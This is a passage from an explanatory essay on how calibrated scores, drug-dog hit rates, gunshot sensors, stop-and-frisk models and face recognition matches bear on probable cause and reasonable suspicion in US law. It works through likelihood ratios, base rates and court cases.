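Model A is calibrated over all 1,000 cars but not among cars searched at night. It gave 250 of the cars searched at night a score of 0.7, but 90% of those 250 contained drugs. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter requirement, multicalibration, to rule out such errors. The developer specifies groups, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated if, in every group, cases scored p turn out positive at a rate close to p.

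To build such a model, the developer looks for a group and a score where the observed rate is too far from the score, gives those people the observed rate as their new score, and repeats. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the process eventually stops. If the groups are night, day, rented and owned, Model A and Model B both end up with the four rates in the table, and Owen gets 0.5 from each.

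This correction works for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and the corrected model is at least as accurate as the original. A developer can list many groups, because the data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups require far more data. Under Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, which they also improve on, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data required by 64. Protecting every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions.

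Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows why the choice of groups matters to a person being judged. In her example, a model is calibrated among black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but not within each sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8.

| Emily's group, among people who score 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
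| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Someone who knew only that the model was calibrated by race would take Emily's 8 to mean 80%. Calibrating by sex as well would fix this example, but Hu argues that the same problem would arise with the next feature. For any imperfect model, one can define a group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the model cannot be calibrated in that group. Her argument counts against the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. It is a weaker objection to using multicalibration to find errors, since checking a model on many groups makes a large error less likely to go unnoticed.

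### Making two models agree

Two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many people. Roth and colleagues use these disagreements to find the groups that need checking. They collect the cases where one model scores well above the other and compare both scores with the outcomes. On the motorway, Model B scores every owned car at night higher than Model A does. Model A predicts drugs in 30% of those cars and Model B in 70%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The actual rate was 50%, so both were wrong. The developer moves both scores to 0.5, does the same for rented cars by day, and continues until the models nearly agree about almost everyone.

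Each step reduces the squared error of at least one model, so agreement comes quickly. The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use. But both sides must accept the same data, and the corrected models may no longer be the simple points systems that prison staff can read.

Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement between the models but not accuracy. Both motorway models gave rented cars at night a score of 0.7 and owned cars by day a score of 0.3, so the procedure leaves those scores unchanged, although 90% of the first group and 10% of the second contained drugs. Both models were perfectly calibrated before the procedure and are miscalibrated after it, even though their squared error is lower. A developer who reconciles two models should therefore recheck their calibration.

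A few people will still get conflicting scores. Roth and colleagues suggest either referring these cases to a panel of experts or using the more favourable forecast, which is feasible if such cases are rare. Singh and Castillo would give each inmate the lowest of the scores from their 78 systems, on the principle that doubt should benefit the person whose liberty is at stake. Compared with an ordinary model of the same type, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

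The same idea can be taken too far with forensic evidence. If a DNA profile occurs in 1 in 10 people in one population and 1 in 100 million in another, always using the first figure would make a match almost worthless as evidence, even when the second population is clearly the relevant one.

Taking the lowest score also worsens calibration. If Owen and the other drivers with conflicting scores all received the lower of their two scores, 750 cars would have a score of 0.3, and about 37% of them would contain drugs. An agency that wants to favour the suspect can do so more openly by raising the threshold.

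### How much evidence is behind the number?

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that evidence has a weight as well as a balance. Probability expresses the balance, which is how far the evidence favours a claim, while weight is the amount of relevant evidence. A score of 0.9 expresses the same balance whether it is based on ten past cases or ten thousand, but it has much more weight with ten thousand.

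Statisticians can express part of this difference as an interval. The table uses Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

| Past cases with this score | Positive | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

The 1920 weather record that Silva Filho and colleagues reprint includes an even smaller sample. The forecaster gave a chance of rain above 90% only once, and it rained. His success rate at that level was 100%, with an interval from 21% to 100%.

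These intervals cover only sampling error. Each of Owen's scores comes from 500 cars, so the interval around his 0.3 runs from 26% to 34% and the one around his 0.7 from 66% to 74%. Both intervals are correct even though they do not overlap, because they describe different groups of cars. An officer who learns both facts about Owen moves to 0.5. That score takes more of the relevant facts into account, so in Keynes's terms it has more weight, even though it looks like knowing less.

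Dale Nance builds on Keynes and treats adequate weight of evidence as a requirement separate from the probability threshold. He would not let a defendant lose when expected evidence is missing. By that test, an officer should not rely on Model B's 0.7 if he can see that the car is not rented and the records show that rental status matters.

Suppose all the relevant facts are known and the only weakness is the small number of past cases. The law could then compare its standard with either the estimate or the lower end of the interval. Kaplan's rule supports using the estimate, because the expected harm of a decision depends on the average probability, not on the spread around it. A careful estimate already makes some allowance for a small sample, so after nine positives in ten cases the best estimate may not be 90%. A Bayesian who began by treating every rate as equally likely would give the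 next case a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being positive. After 9,000 positives in 10,000 cases, the same calculation gives almost exactly 90%.

Using the lower end of the interval would be a mistake in ordinary civil cases. If 55 of 100 similar past claims were sound, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 64%. The plaintiff would lose because 45% is below 50%, even though she is more likely right than wrong, and the preponderance standard is supposed to divide the risk of error about equally. Choosing a 95% interval over a 90% one would also create a second standard of proof that no legislature had set.

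The lower end of the interval is more suitable when the state decides whether to adopt a tool. If the true rate behind a score of 0.9 is 60%, the tool will be wrong about four in ten of the people with that score until somebody notices. The state can also collect more outcomes before relying on the tool, which a defendant usually can't do. It would make sense to apply the standard to the estimate in each case, but to let an agency use a score only once the lower end of that score's interval meets the standard. If 95% of the cases with a given score were positive, an agency would need about 200 recorded outcomes to show that the rate was above the 0.91 derived from Blackstone's ratio.

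## Can a detector with a known hit rate justify a stop or a search?

Judges who assess probable cause seldom know how often similar evidence has proved correct. Drug-detection dogs are an exception, because many handlers log what they find after each alert and defence lawyers can ask for the logs. American appeal courts have therefore had to decide whether a dog that is right 58% of the time, or 43%, is accurate enough to establish probable cause. The alert often settles whether a search was lawful, because officers need no justification to lead a dog around the outside of a car during a traffic stop but need probable cause to search inside.

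### Tests or field records?

In 2006 a sheriff's officer in Florida, William Wheetley, pulled over Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. The truck contained none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but it had 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

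Florida's highest court ruled the first search unlawful. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could tell how often Aldo was wrong. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which FindLaw reproduces, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, a court may presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause. The defendant can challenge the tests or argue that the handler prompted the dog, but the state doesn't have to produce field records.

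The Court distrusted field records because they omit some errors and can count correct alerts as mistakes. When a dog ignores a car that contains drugs, nobody searches it, so nobody learns of the mistake. When officers find nothing after an alert, the drugs may be too well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a test, the examiners know where the drugs are, so they can tell whether the dog was right.

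There are good reasons to prefer tests as a measure of the dog, but probable cause concerns the car, and a test result cannot give the probability that a car contains drugs without a base rate. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If half the cars in a test contain drugs, 95% of the dog's alerts are right. On a road where 2% of cars contain drugs, 28% of its alerts are right. In 2006, the law professor Richard Myers used Bayes' theorem to argue that an alert alone cannot establish probable cause.

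Tests also measure whether a dog detects the odour of drugs, while the legal question is how likely a search is to find drugs. The Supreme Court said that a dog recognises an odour, not a drug, and should alert even if the drug has gone. A search after such an alert will find no drugs. Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, criticises the Court for counting these alerts as correct. A dog with perfect test results can have a poor hit rate if many cars smell of drugs but contain none.

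In *State v. Barritt* (2026), the Idaho Supreme Court upheld a search involving a drug dog named Payk because he had a perfect record in controlled settings. His handler testified that Payk had to find every hidden drug, with no false alerts, to keep his certificate. During a fifteen-day period before Joshua Barritt's arrest, Payk alerted to seven cars, and officers found drugs or related items in three. Barritt argued unsuccessfully that this 43% hit rate was too low.

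One of the three successes was Barritt's own car. Since a search has to be justified by what the officer knew beforehand, the relevant record was two successes in six alerts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 70%. Fifteen days of alerts can't show whether Payk was reliable. The handler said he logged every deployment and had worked with Payk for four years, so a much better estimate was possible.

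He also had an explanation for each of the four failures. He had smelled marijuana in one car. For the other three, he pointed to air fresheners and the driver's history of marijuana use in one case, a brother who smoked it in another, and the occupants' long drug history in the third. If a relative's marijuana use is enough to count a failed search as a correct alert, hardly any alert will count as wrong.

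### The hit rates that courts have accepted

Twelve years before *Florida v. Harris*, the Seventh Circuit took the opposite view of the evidence in *United States v. Limares* (2001). The court said a warrant application need not give a dog's scores "on their final exams", because performance in the field is what matters. The dog, Wendy, had alerted to a mailed parcel of methamphetamine. Agents had found drugs after 62% of her alerts and cash after another 31%; the other 7% were plainly wrong. Some of the cash probably carried drug residue from dealers' hands. The court held that even if every alert to cash was a mistake, 62% would satisfy the preponderance standard, and probable cause requires less.

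In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ludwig* (2011), a driver complained that a drug dog's alerts had led to a seizable quantity of drugs only 58% of the time. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. He preferred to rely on the dog's certification, and he doubted that anyone could put a number on a strange travel story or a driver's slowness to pull over. But he added that 58% would be enough if the court had to name a figure. The hit rate also depended on what counted as a hit. The trial judge had put the same dog's record at 72% to 80% because he included alerts where police found only drug residue or paraphernalia.

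In *United States v. Donnelly* (2007), the Eighth Circuit accepted an alert from a dog that was right at least 54% of the time, but did not rely on the alert alone. The driver had fallen asleep in daylight and sideswiped a lorry, and he hesitated only when a trooper asked him about methamphetamine and marijuana. The court held that these facts gave reasonable suspicion and that the alert raised it to probable cause.

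The Eighth Circuit later drew a general rule from such cases. In *United States v. Collier* (2024), it referred to "our circuit's 50-percent standard", under which a trained dog's alert normally establishes probable cause if the dog's field accuracy exceeds 50%. The court added in a footnote that a less accurate dog can still contribute to probable cause alongside other evidence. The standard comes close to the fixed percentage that the Supreme Court has refused to adopt, although it sets a level at which police can safely rely on an alert, not a minimum for probable cause.

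Courts have accepted dogs with hit rates from 43%, in a 2014 Fourth Circuit decision, to 62% and above. That range includes the 45% to 50% that surveyed judges give on average for probable cause. Ordinary dogs' hit rates may fall near the bottom of the range. According to Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants*, the *Chicago Tribune* examined traffic stops in the Chicago suburbs from 2007 to 2009 and found that police recovered drugs or paraphernalia from 44% of the cars to which dogs had alerted.

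A change in the law can lower a drug dog's hit rate without any change in the dog. Congress legalised hemp in 2018, and some hemp smells identical to illegal marijuana. George Ostertag relied on this to challenge the search of his car in Wyoming, where officers found a pistol he could not lawfully own after a dog alerted to the car. The Tenth Circuit upheld the search in *United States v. Ostertag* (2026). Ostertag did not dispute the dog's reliability on appeal, so the court did not have to decide how much hemp weakens an alert. Its reasoning is still uncomfortable, because it held that a sniff hardly invades privacy since an odour does not necessarily show that a drug is present, but also that the alert to the odour gave probable cause.

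### A dog that alerts to almost every car

*United States v. Bentley* (7th Cir. 2015) shows why a hit rate is not enough. Lex, a drug-detection dog, alerted on 93% of the cars he sniffed, and officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts. His handler rewarded every alert with a rubber hose stuffed with a sock, which the court called a terrible way to promote accuracy. The court still accepted 59.5% as good enough, but warned that this should not become "a race to the bottom".

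Out of 100 cars, Lex would alert to 93, and about 55 of those would contain drugs. In the best case for Lex, the other seven contained none. A car then had a 55% chance of containing drugs before Lex checked it, and his alert raised that to 59.5%. If some of the seven did contain drugs, the alert raised the probability by less, and if five did, the alert slightly lowered it.

Raptor, the dog in the Eighth Circuit's 2024 case, had a very different record. In 158 deployments he alerted 73 times, and officers found drugs after 71 of those alerts. The table compares the two dogs on the same generous assumption that neither ever missed any drugs.

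| | Lex | Raptor |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments that led to an alert | 93% | 46% |
| Chance of drugs before the alert | 55% | 45% |
| Chance of drugs after the alert | 59.5% | 97% |
| Alerts where there were no drugs | 84% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | over 40 |

Raptor's alert would be strong evidence even if the assumption were badly wrong. If he had missed drugs in half of the deployments without an alert, his likelihood ratio would still be about 14.

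Lex's hit rate mostly reflected the officers' choice of cars. Police in Bloomington, Illinois, called him only when they already suspected drugs, so the cars he sniffed were likely to contain them. If officers led him past ordinary traffic in which 2% of cars contained drugs, his alert would raise the probability that a particular car contained drugs from 2% to about 2.4%. The judges in Wendy's case had noticed that her success might likewise be "just a mirror" of the agents' skill in choosing parcels, but nobody had pursued this possibility at the hearing.

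The arithmetic also casts doubt on treating such an alert as the decisive fact. If 59.5% is enough for probable cause, 55% probably is too, so the officers may often have had probable cause before Lex got out of the car. In Larry Bentley's case, the government conceded that they did not have probable cause at that point, but the Seventh Circuit thought the concession hasty because Bentley had changed his story and carried far more cash than he had admitted.

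Courts can also count the same suspicion twice. If officers call a dog only to suspicious cars, its hit rate already reflects the nervous drivers and odd stories that made the officers suspicious. A judge who starts from that hit rate and then adds the driver's nervousness will overestimate the chance of drugs. Courts could detect the problem with a dog like Lex with almost no effort by asking how often it alerts, as well as how often it is right.

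### Gunshot sensors

A gunshot sensor directs police to a place. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. When several of them pick up a bang, software works out the location from the differences in when the sound reached each one. Sound travels about 34 metres in a tenth of a second, so a microphone that records the bang a tenth of a second later than another is about 34 metres farther from the source. The software then classifies the noise, and an employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within about a minute.

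Two city audits compared alerts with what officers found. Chicago's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 on 50,176 alerts over seventeen months. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller published an audit in 2024 that included 940 alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 shootings (13%), judged 47 alerts unfounded (5%), and could not confirm a shooting in the remaining 771.

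The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, a figure that relies on police customers to report mistakes. Most alerts are never confirmed as gunfire or ruled out. Shooters drive off, officers miss cartridge cases in the dark, and revolvers do not eject any. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire in the New York sample could therefore lie anywhere from 13% to 95%. A developer could not calibrate a score on such data without a better way to establish what happened.

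Even a correct alert doesn't identify the person who fired. Suppose that half of all alerts are caused by gunfire, and that the gunman is still nearby in half of those cases when the police arrive. If officers find five people on the street and have nothing else to distinguish them, each has a 5% chance of being the gunman. If they find only one person, the chance is 25%, which is much closer to the 31% that federal judges gave for reasonable suspicion.

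Courts have approved stops that resemble the second case. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped the only car they saw leaving a street a few minutes after two ShotSpotter alerts and an emergency call about gunshots. The Seventh Circuit upheld the stop by two votes to one, but questioned whether a single alert would have been enough. Diane Wood, who had written the opinion about Lex, dissented. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), officers in Milwaukee reached the scene within about a minute and saw one man. He walked faster when he noticed them, felt around his left side and turned that side away. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that they had reasonable suspicion. In both cases the alert helped show that a crime had happened, and other facts connected someone to it.

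Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or pat down a person there. This is a weaker use of the technology because that frequency is a base rate for the neighbourhood and is the same for everyone who lives in it.

### The odds behind three million stops

Officers can also act as detectors. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used the forms that New York police completed for about three million stops between 2008 and 2012. They concentrated on roughly 760,000 stops in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon, and estimated how likely the officer had been to find one.

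Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. The facts included the time and place, a description of the person, and the reasons the officer had ticked on the form, such as a suspicious bulge. The researchers fitted the model to stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012. Its probabilities for the later stops closely matched how often officers found a weapon, and the AUC was about 0.83.

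In more than 40% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. Surveyed judges put reasonable suspicion at 31% to 42% on average. Few people would require a probability that high for a short conversation on the pavement, but 1% is hard to defend even as a policy. Under Kaplan's rule, a stop with a 1% chance of finding a weapon is worthwhile only if failing to stop an armed person is at least 99 times as bad as stopping an unarmed one.

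The police might reply that officers see things a form leaves out, but the calibration check limits the force of this reply. Among stops with estimates below 1%, officers found a weapon less than 1% of the time, whatever else they had noticed. If unrecorded observations justified some of those stops, the others were even weaker than the model suggests. A better reply is that officers did not search everyone they stopped, so they missed some weapons and the true rates were somewhat higher.

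The researchers also used the model to identify which stops were worth making. Making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimates would have recovered more than half of the weapons. A simple points system based on three of the officer's reasons for the stop (a suspicious object, a suspicious bulge, and sights or sounds of criminal activity) worked nearly as well. This rule suits *Terry v. Ohio* better than the full regression because an officer can state those grounds in court. The rule applies only to people like those the police had already chosen to stop, since nobody knows how many other pedestrians were armed.

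### An 80% chance of drugs

Lawyers generally agree that an officer may stop a man with a suspicious bulge in his coat, but they disagree about relying on a computer's prediction that has no visible connection with what the person is doing. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines an officer who stops a car for rolling through a traffic light. Her computer then shows a prediction, from a model that is accurate 80% of the time, that the car contains illegal drugs. She opens the boot because of the prediction and finds them. The legal question is whether she had probable cause for the search.

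The answer depends first on what "accurate 80% of the time" means. If 2% of cars carry drugs and the model classifies 80% of both kinds of car correctly, its likelihood ratio is 4, and a flagged car has only about a 7.5% chance of containing drugs. With the same 2%, a model that never flagged a car would be 98% accurate. The case is interesting only if 80% is the hit rate, meaning that four out of five flagged cars contain drugs.

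On that reading, Goldberg has the most direct reason to allow the search. She would keep the flexible standard for an officer's own observations, but she argues that its advantages disappear when police "outsource their intuition" to a dog, a DNA match or a machine. For those cases she wants measured error rates and a numerical minimum for probable cause. The vagueness of the current standard also compounds, because each reviewer defers to the one before. She asks whether a magistrate who sees a 35% chance of finding evidence should issue a warrant if a reasonable officer could see 60%. With a fixed minimum, the magistrate would at least know what figure the officer had to reach. A properly measured 80% hit rate would pass any minimum near 50%.

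Max Minzner's *Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause* (2009) similarly argues that judges should consider how often an officer's earlier searches found what the officer expected. For the flagged car, a judge would want to know how often searches prompted by the model had succeeded, and whether this officer's success rate was higher or lower than that of others who used it. That would help show whether the tool's hit rate had fallen since its developer tested it.

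Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, also wants numerical standards, partly so that people can openly debate what the numbers should be. He cites research in which statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgements. However, he would not let an officer rely on the prediction alone. Search law requires individualised suspicion, and he thinks present algorithms generalise too broadly and take too little account of what the particular person has done. Developers could add information about conduct, or police could combine the prediction with their own observations. In either case, judges would need to see which factors the model uses, to make sure race is not among them.

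Michael Rich's 2016 article on what he calls automated suspicion algorithms focuses on the facts a model lacks. Suppose the model flagged a car because of the previous owner's trips, and the driver shows the officer papers proving that she bought it yesterday. The 80% hit rate describes flagged cars in general, but the officer now has a good reason to think this one is different. Rich would therefore treat the prediction as one fact for a human to weigh with the others.

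This is a sound reason to let new facts override a score, but it leaves open whether a score can be enough when there are no such facts. A drug dog's alert is based on even less information than an algorithm's score, yet the Supreme Court lets the alert establish probable cause unless the defendant undermines it. Courts could treat a well-tested model's score the same way.

Berman rejects that conclusion. She accepts that accuracy is necessary for individualised suspicion but argues that it is never sufficient, so a 99% model would not help the officer either. In her view, the requirement also protects human dignity, individual autonomy and fair procedure. She concedes that the line between individualised and general evidence is hard to draw. For example, if a reliable study finds drugs in 60% of the rooms in a college dormitory, the figure is specific to that building but applies equally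 to every room in it.

Drug dogs are awkward for Berman's position, because courts accept their alerts despite a known error rate. The sensitivity test offers a way to distinguish these alerts from predictions based on the owner's address and past arrests, since only a good dog's alert depends on what is in the car. This distinction fits her concern for autonomy, because people can change what they carry much more easily than where they live or what they did years ago. But Lex alerted to at least 84% of the cars in which officers found no drugs, so leaving the drugs at home would have made little difference to his response. The court still accepted his alert as evidence about Bentley's car. Judges seem more ready to ask whether evidence comes from the right kind of source than whether it carries any information.

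Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *"Plausible Cause"* (2017) that officers must instead be able to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine the reasoning and consider innocent accounts. An unexplained flag fails this test at 80% or any other hit rate. The same flag might pass if the officer could add that the car had made five overnight trips to a known smuggling route and stayed an hour each time. A drug dog can't explain its alert, but people understand why the smell of cocaine suggests that cocaine is present. Requiring an explanation may rule out the most accurate model, and a less accurate one will lead to more searches of innocent people.

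Jane Bambauer's *Hassle* (2015) is about those people. It argues that the useful purpose of requiring individualised evidence is to limit "hassle", the chance that an innocent person will be stopped or searched. A hit rate does not measure this. If police searched every room in the dormitory where 60% contain drugs, they would have a higher hit rate than many dogs, but they would search every innocent student. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 100,000 cars on a road carry drugs, and a model flags 100 cars. With a hit rate of 80%, police search 20 of the 98,000 innocent drivers, or about one in 4,900. Bambauer's approach would favour this search more than Berman's does, as long as police did not run so many models that innocent drivers were stopped every week.

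Hassle is the false positive rate, which is also the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Judges who asked for it would learn how much a detector adds to the evidence and how many innocent people it affects. The rate depends on which innocent people they count. Lex alerted to most of the clean cars he sniffed, but he sniffed few of the cars that passed through Bloomington, so the average innocent driver faced little risk of a false alert. To calculate either rate, police would have to record the deployments that found nothing. In Florida, Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that ended in an arrest.

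## Does a face recognition match amount to probable cause?

A drug dog checks one car at a time, but a face recognition search compares the suspect's picture with every face in a database. Software that almost never confuses two people can still match the picture to an innocent person, because a single search makes millions of comparisons. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio murder case, the ACLU and its co-signatories count at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on a wrong match. The count leaves out arrests after correct matches, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

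### How a search works

Police begin with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the templates of stored faces, which may come from arrest photographs, driving licences or the internet. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns a candidate list ranked from the highest score down.

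A face recognition search can return a list of candidates even if the culprit is not in the database. If he is in the database, he may be anywhere on the list or missing from it. A Detroit police employee testified that searches there could return as many as 500 candidates. A former Detroit police chief estimated that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. Picking names at random from lists of 25 that always included the culprit would, on average, produce the same error rate.

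Some systems print the similarity score as a percentage. The score measures how alike two templates are on a scale that the developer chose, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the developer squared every score, 93% would become 86% and the candidates would stay in the same order. Two candidates in one search can both score 93%, although their chances of being the culprit cannot add up to more than 100%.

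### One hit in three

Suppose a database holds one picture each of a million people, and the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database. If he is, the software has a 95% chance of matching him. The expected numbers of hits in one search are

true hits = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

false hits = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1.

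So about 32% of hits are right (0.475 of every 1.475). A match is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 950,000, but each person in the database had only a 1 in 2 million chance of being the culprit before the search.

The chance that a hit is the culprit also depends on how many people the search returns. When searches average one false hit, a search is as likely to produce exactly one false hit as none. A lone hit is therefore right 47.5% of the time, the same rate at which the software finds the culprit. If the search returns two people, each has a 32% chance of being the culprit, and if it returns three, each has a 24% chance.

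These figures do not clearly fall short of probable cause. The surveyed judges put that standard at 45% to 50% on average, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of all three men in *Maryland v. Pringle*. A lone hit in this example is about as reliable as an alert from some of the detection dogs that courts have accepted.

Larger databases make the problem worse. At the same rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of ten million people produces ten false hits on average, so only about 9% of hits are right even if the culprit is certain to be in the database. Clearview AI, a company that sells searches to police, advertises more than 70 billion pictures copied from the internet. At that error rate, each search would return about 70,000 wrong pictures. A system of that size needs a much stricter match threshold, which also makes it miss more culprits.

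The ACLU relies on 2019 results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms. The gap between groups varied with the algorithm and the kind of search, but in the worst cases the software misidentified Asian and African American people 100 times as often as white men. Algorithms have improved since then, so this figure is a poor guide to current products. The ACLU also quotes a statement that even the best algorithms can be wrong more than 20% of the time in tests. That figure does not separate missed culprits from false matches, so it cannot be used in the calculation above. A police department needs the false match rate for its own version of the software, at its own threshold, and for people who resemble the suspect.

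### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A developer can convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios by running the software on pictures of known people. Some pairs of pictures show the same person twice, and others show two different people. For a score s,

likelihood ratio = P(s | same person) / P(s | different people).

Few pairs have any given score, so the developer fits a smooth curve to each set. The table uses invented figures. Its last column gives the chance that a person in the database of a million is the culprit, if the score is the only evidence against him.

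| Score and probe image | Same-person pairs with this score | Different-person pairs with this score | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, sharp | 30 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 30 million | 94% |
| 93%, sharp | 4 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 400,000 | 17% |
| 93%, blurred | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The blurred picture would still be strong evidence against someone whom detectives already suspected. Suppose they had narrowed the case to ten equally likely suspects, with a 50% chance that the culprit was among them. Each suspect would start with odds of 1 to 19, and a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise the probability that the matched man was the culprit to 99.8%, assuming the culprit was not his brother, who might look like him. The software can therefore report a calibrated likelihood ratio without other information about the case,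 but a calibrated probability requires that information.

Image quality changes the likelihood ratio because it changes how often each score occurs. Blur, a turned head, a cap or bad lighting can lower the score when two pictures show the same person, and blur can also make different people look more alike. The ACLU cites a 2024 report by the US National Academies that found combining several of these faults reduces accuracy further. The test pairs used for calibration therefore have to resemble the picture in the case. A developer who calibrated only on sharp pictures would give the blurred picture's 93% score a likelihood ratio of 400,000, which is forty times too high.

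Developers can at least check these conversions, because they know who is in their test pictures. Photographs of 10,000 people yield about 50 million pairs of different people, enough to observe some very rare errors. But each face appears in thousands of pairs, so one unusual face can distort the result.

### When a person confirms the match

Before police take a face recognition match to a judge, an analyst usually reviews the candidates the software returned, and a detective may show a picture to a witness. According to research cited by the ACLU, reviewers make mistakes about half the time when deciding which candidates match the probe image.

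A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software found the suspect, because the software has already searched a million people for someone who looks like the culprit. If a witness would pick the culprit from a set of photographs 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 10, which would raise the 32% from the earlier example to 83%. But an innocent man whom the software found is probably a lookalike. If the witness would pick him 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises to 42%.

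In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face recognition search had produced her picture, and the victim had picked her from a set of photographs. She spent ten hours in jail before police admitted that they had the wrong person. The ACLU (2024) argued in her lawsuit that a witness identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Judge Judith Levy agreed that such searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". However, Levy dismissed the suit against the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). The victim's identification legally counted as separate evidence, even though it may have added little to the match.

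Police may also receive a match from someone outside the force. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, a suspect in a Maryland bank fraud case, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo that a bank investigator sent to a county detective in 2020. According to the memo, an alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software," that Williams was the woman in the bank's footage, and a comparison with arrest photographs "resulted in the identification". A detective who receives such a memo may not know which database the software searched or how many other names it returned.

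### What judges have decided

The clearest ruling against relying on a match came in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

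Meredith has not found that Kilmer did this. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he had more than the match. The judge also refused him qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, so the ruling implies that a detective in 2024 should already have known not to arrest someone based only on a match. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

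Meredith's wording overstates the software's role. A face search finds that two faces are alike, and a detective then concludes that the man in the database committed the crime. His other reason is more precise. He saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

Two other lawsuits make similar allegations. In the *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that an algorithm wrongly flagged him as the man who tried to lure a child at a McDonald's across the state. He accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation". He repeats this in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which drops the sheriff of Pinellas County as a defendant. Agraz (2026), in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial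 Recognition Match Sues*, describes a suit by Angela Lipps, whom police linked to bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She alleges that investigators relied on the match despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time. Evidence of where someone was can outweigh even a very high similarity score, and in both Osorio's case and Lipps's, that evidence was apparently not hard to find.

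### The match that the judge never saw

The Ohio murder case concerns a search warrant, and police had much more evidence than a face recognition match. A camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another in the back on 14 February 2024 and then running back toward an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching the building on a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence office, which searched them with Clearview and named Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives learned that he was on parole at an apartment in that building. They searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

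In a sworn statement to the judge who issued the warrant, the detective said that police had "received an identification" from the office, but did not mention face recognition. The office had called the result a lead in its report, and the face recognition search had returned at least eight candidate pictures. The trial judge excluded everything police found in the apartment.

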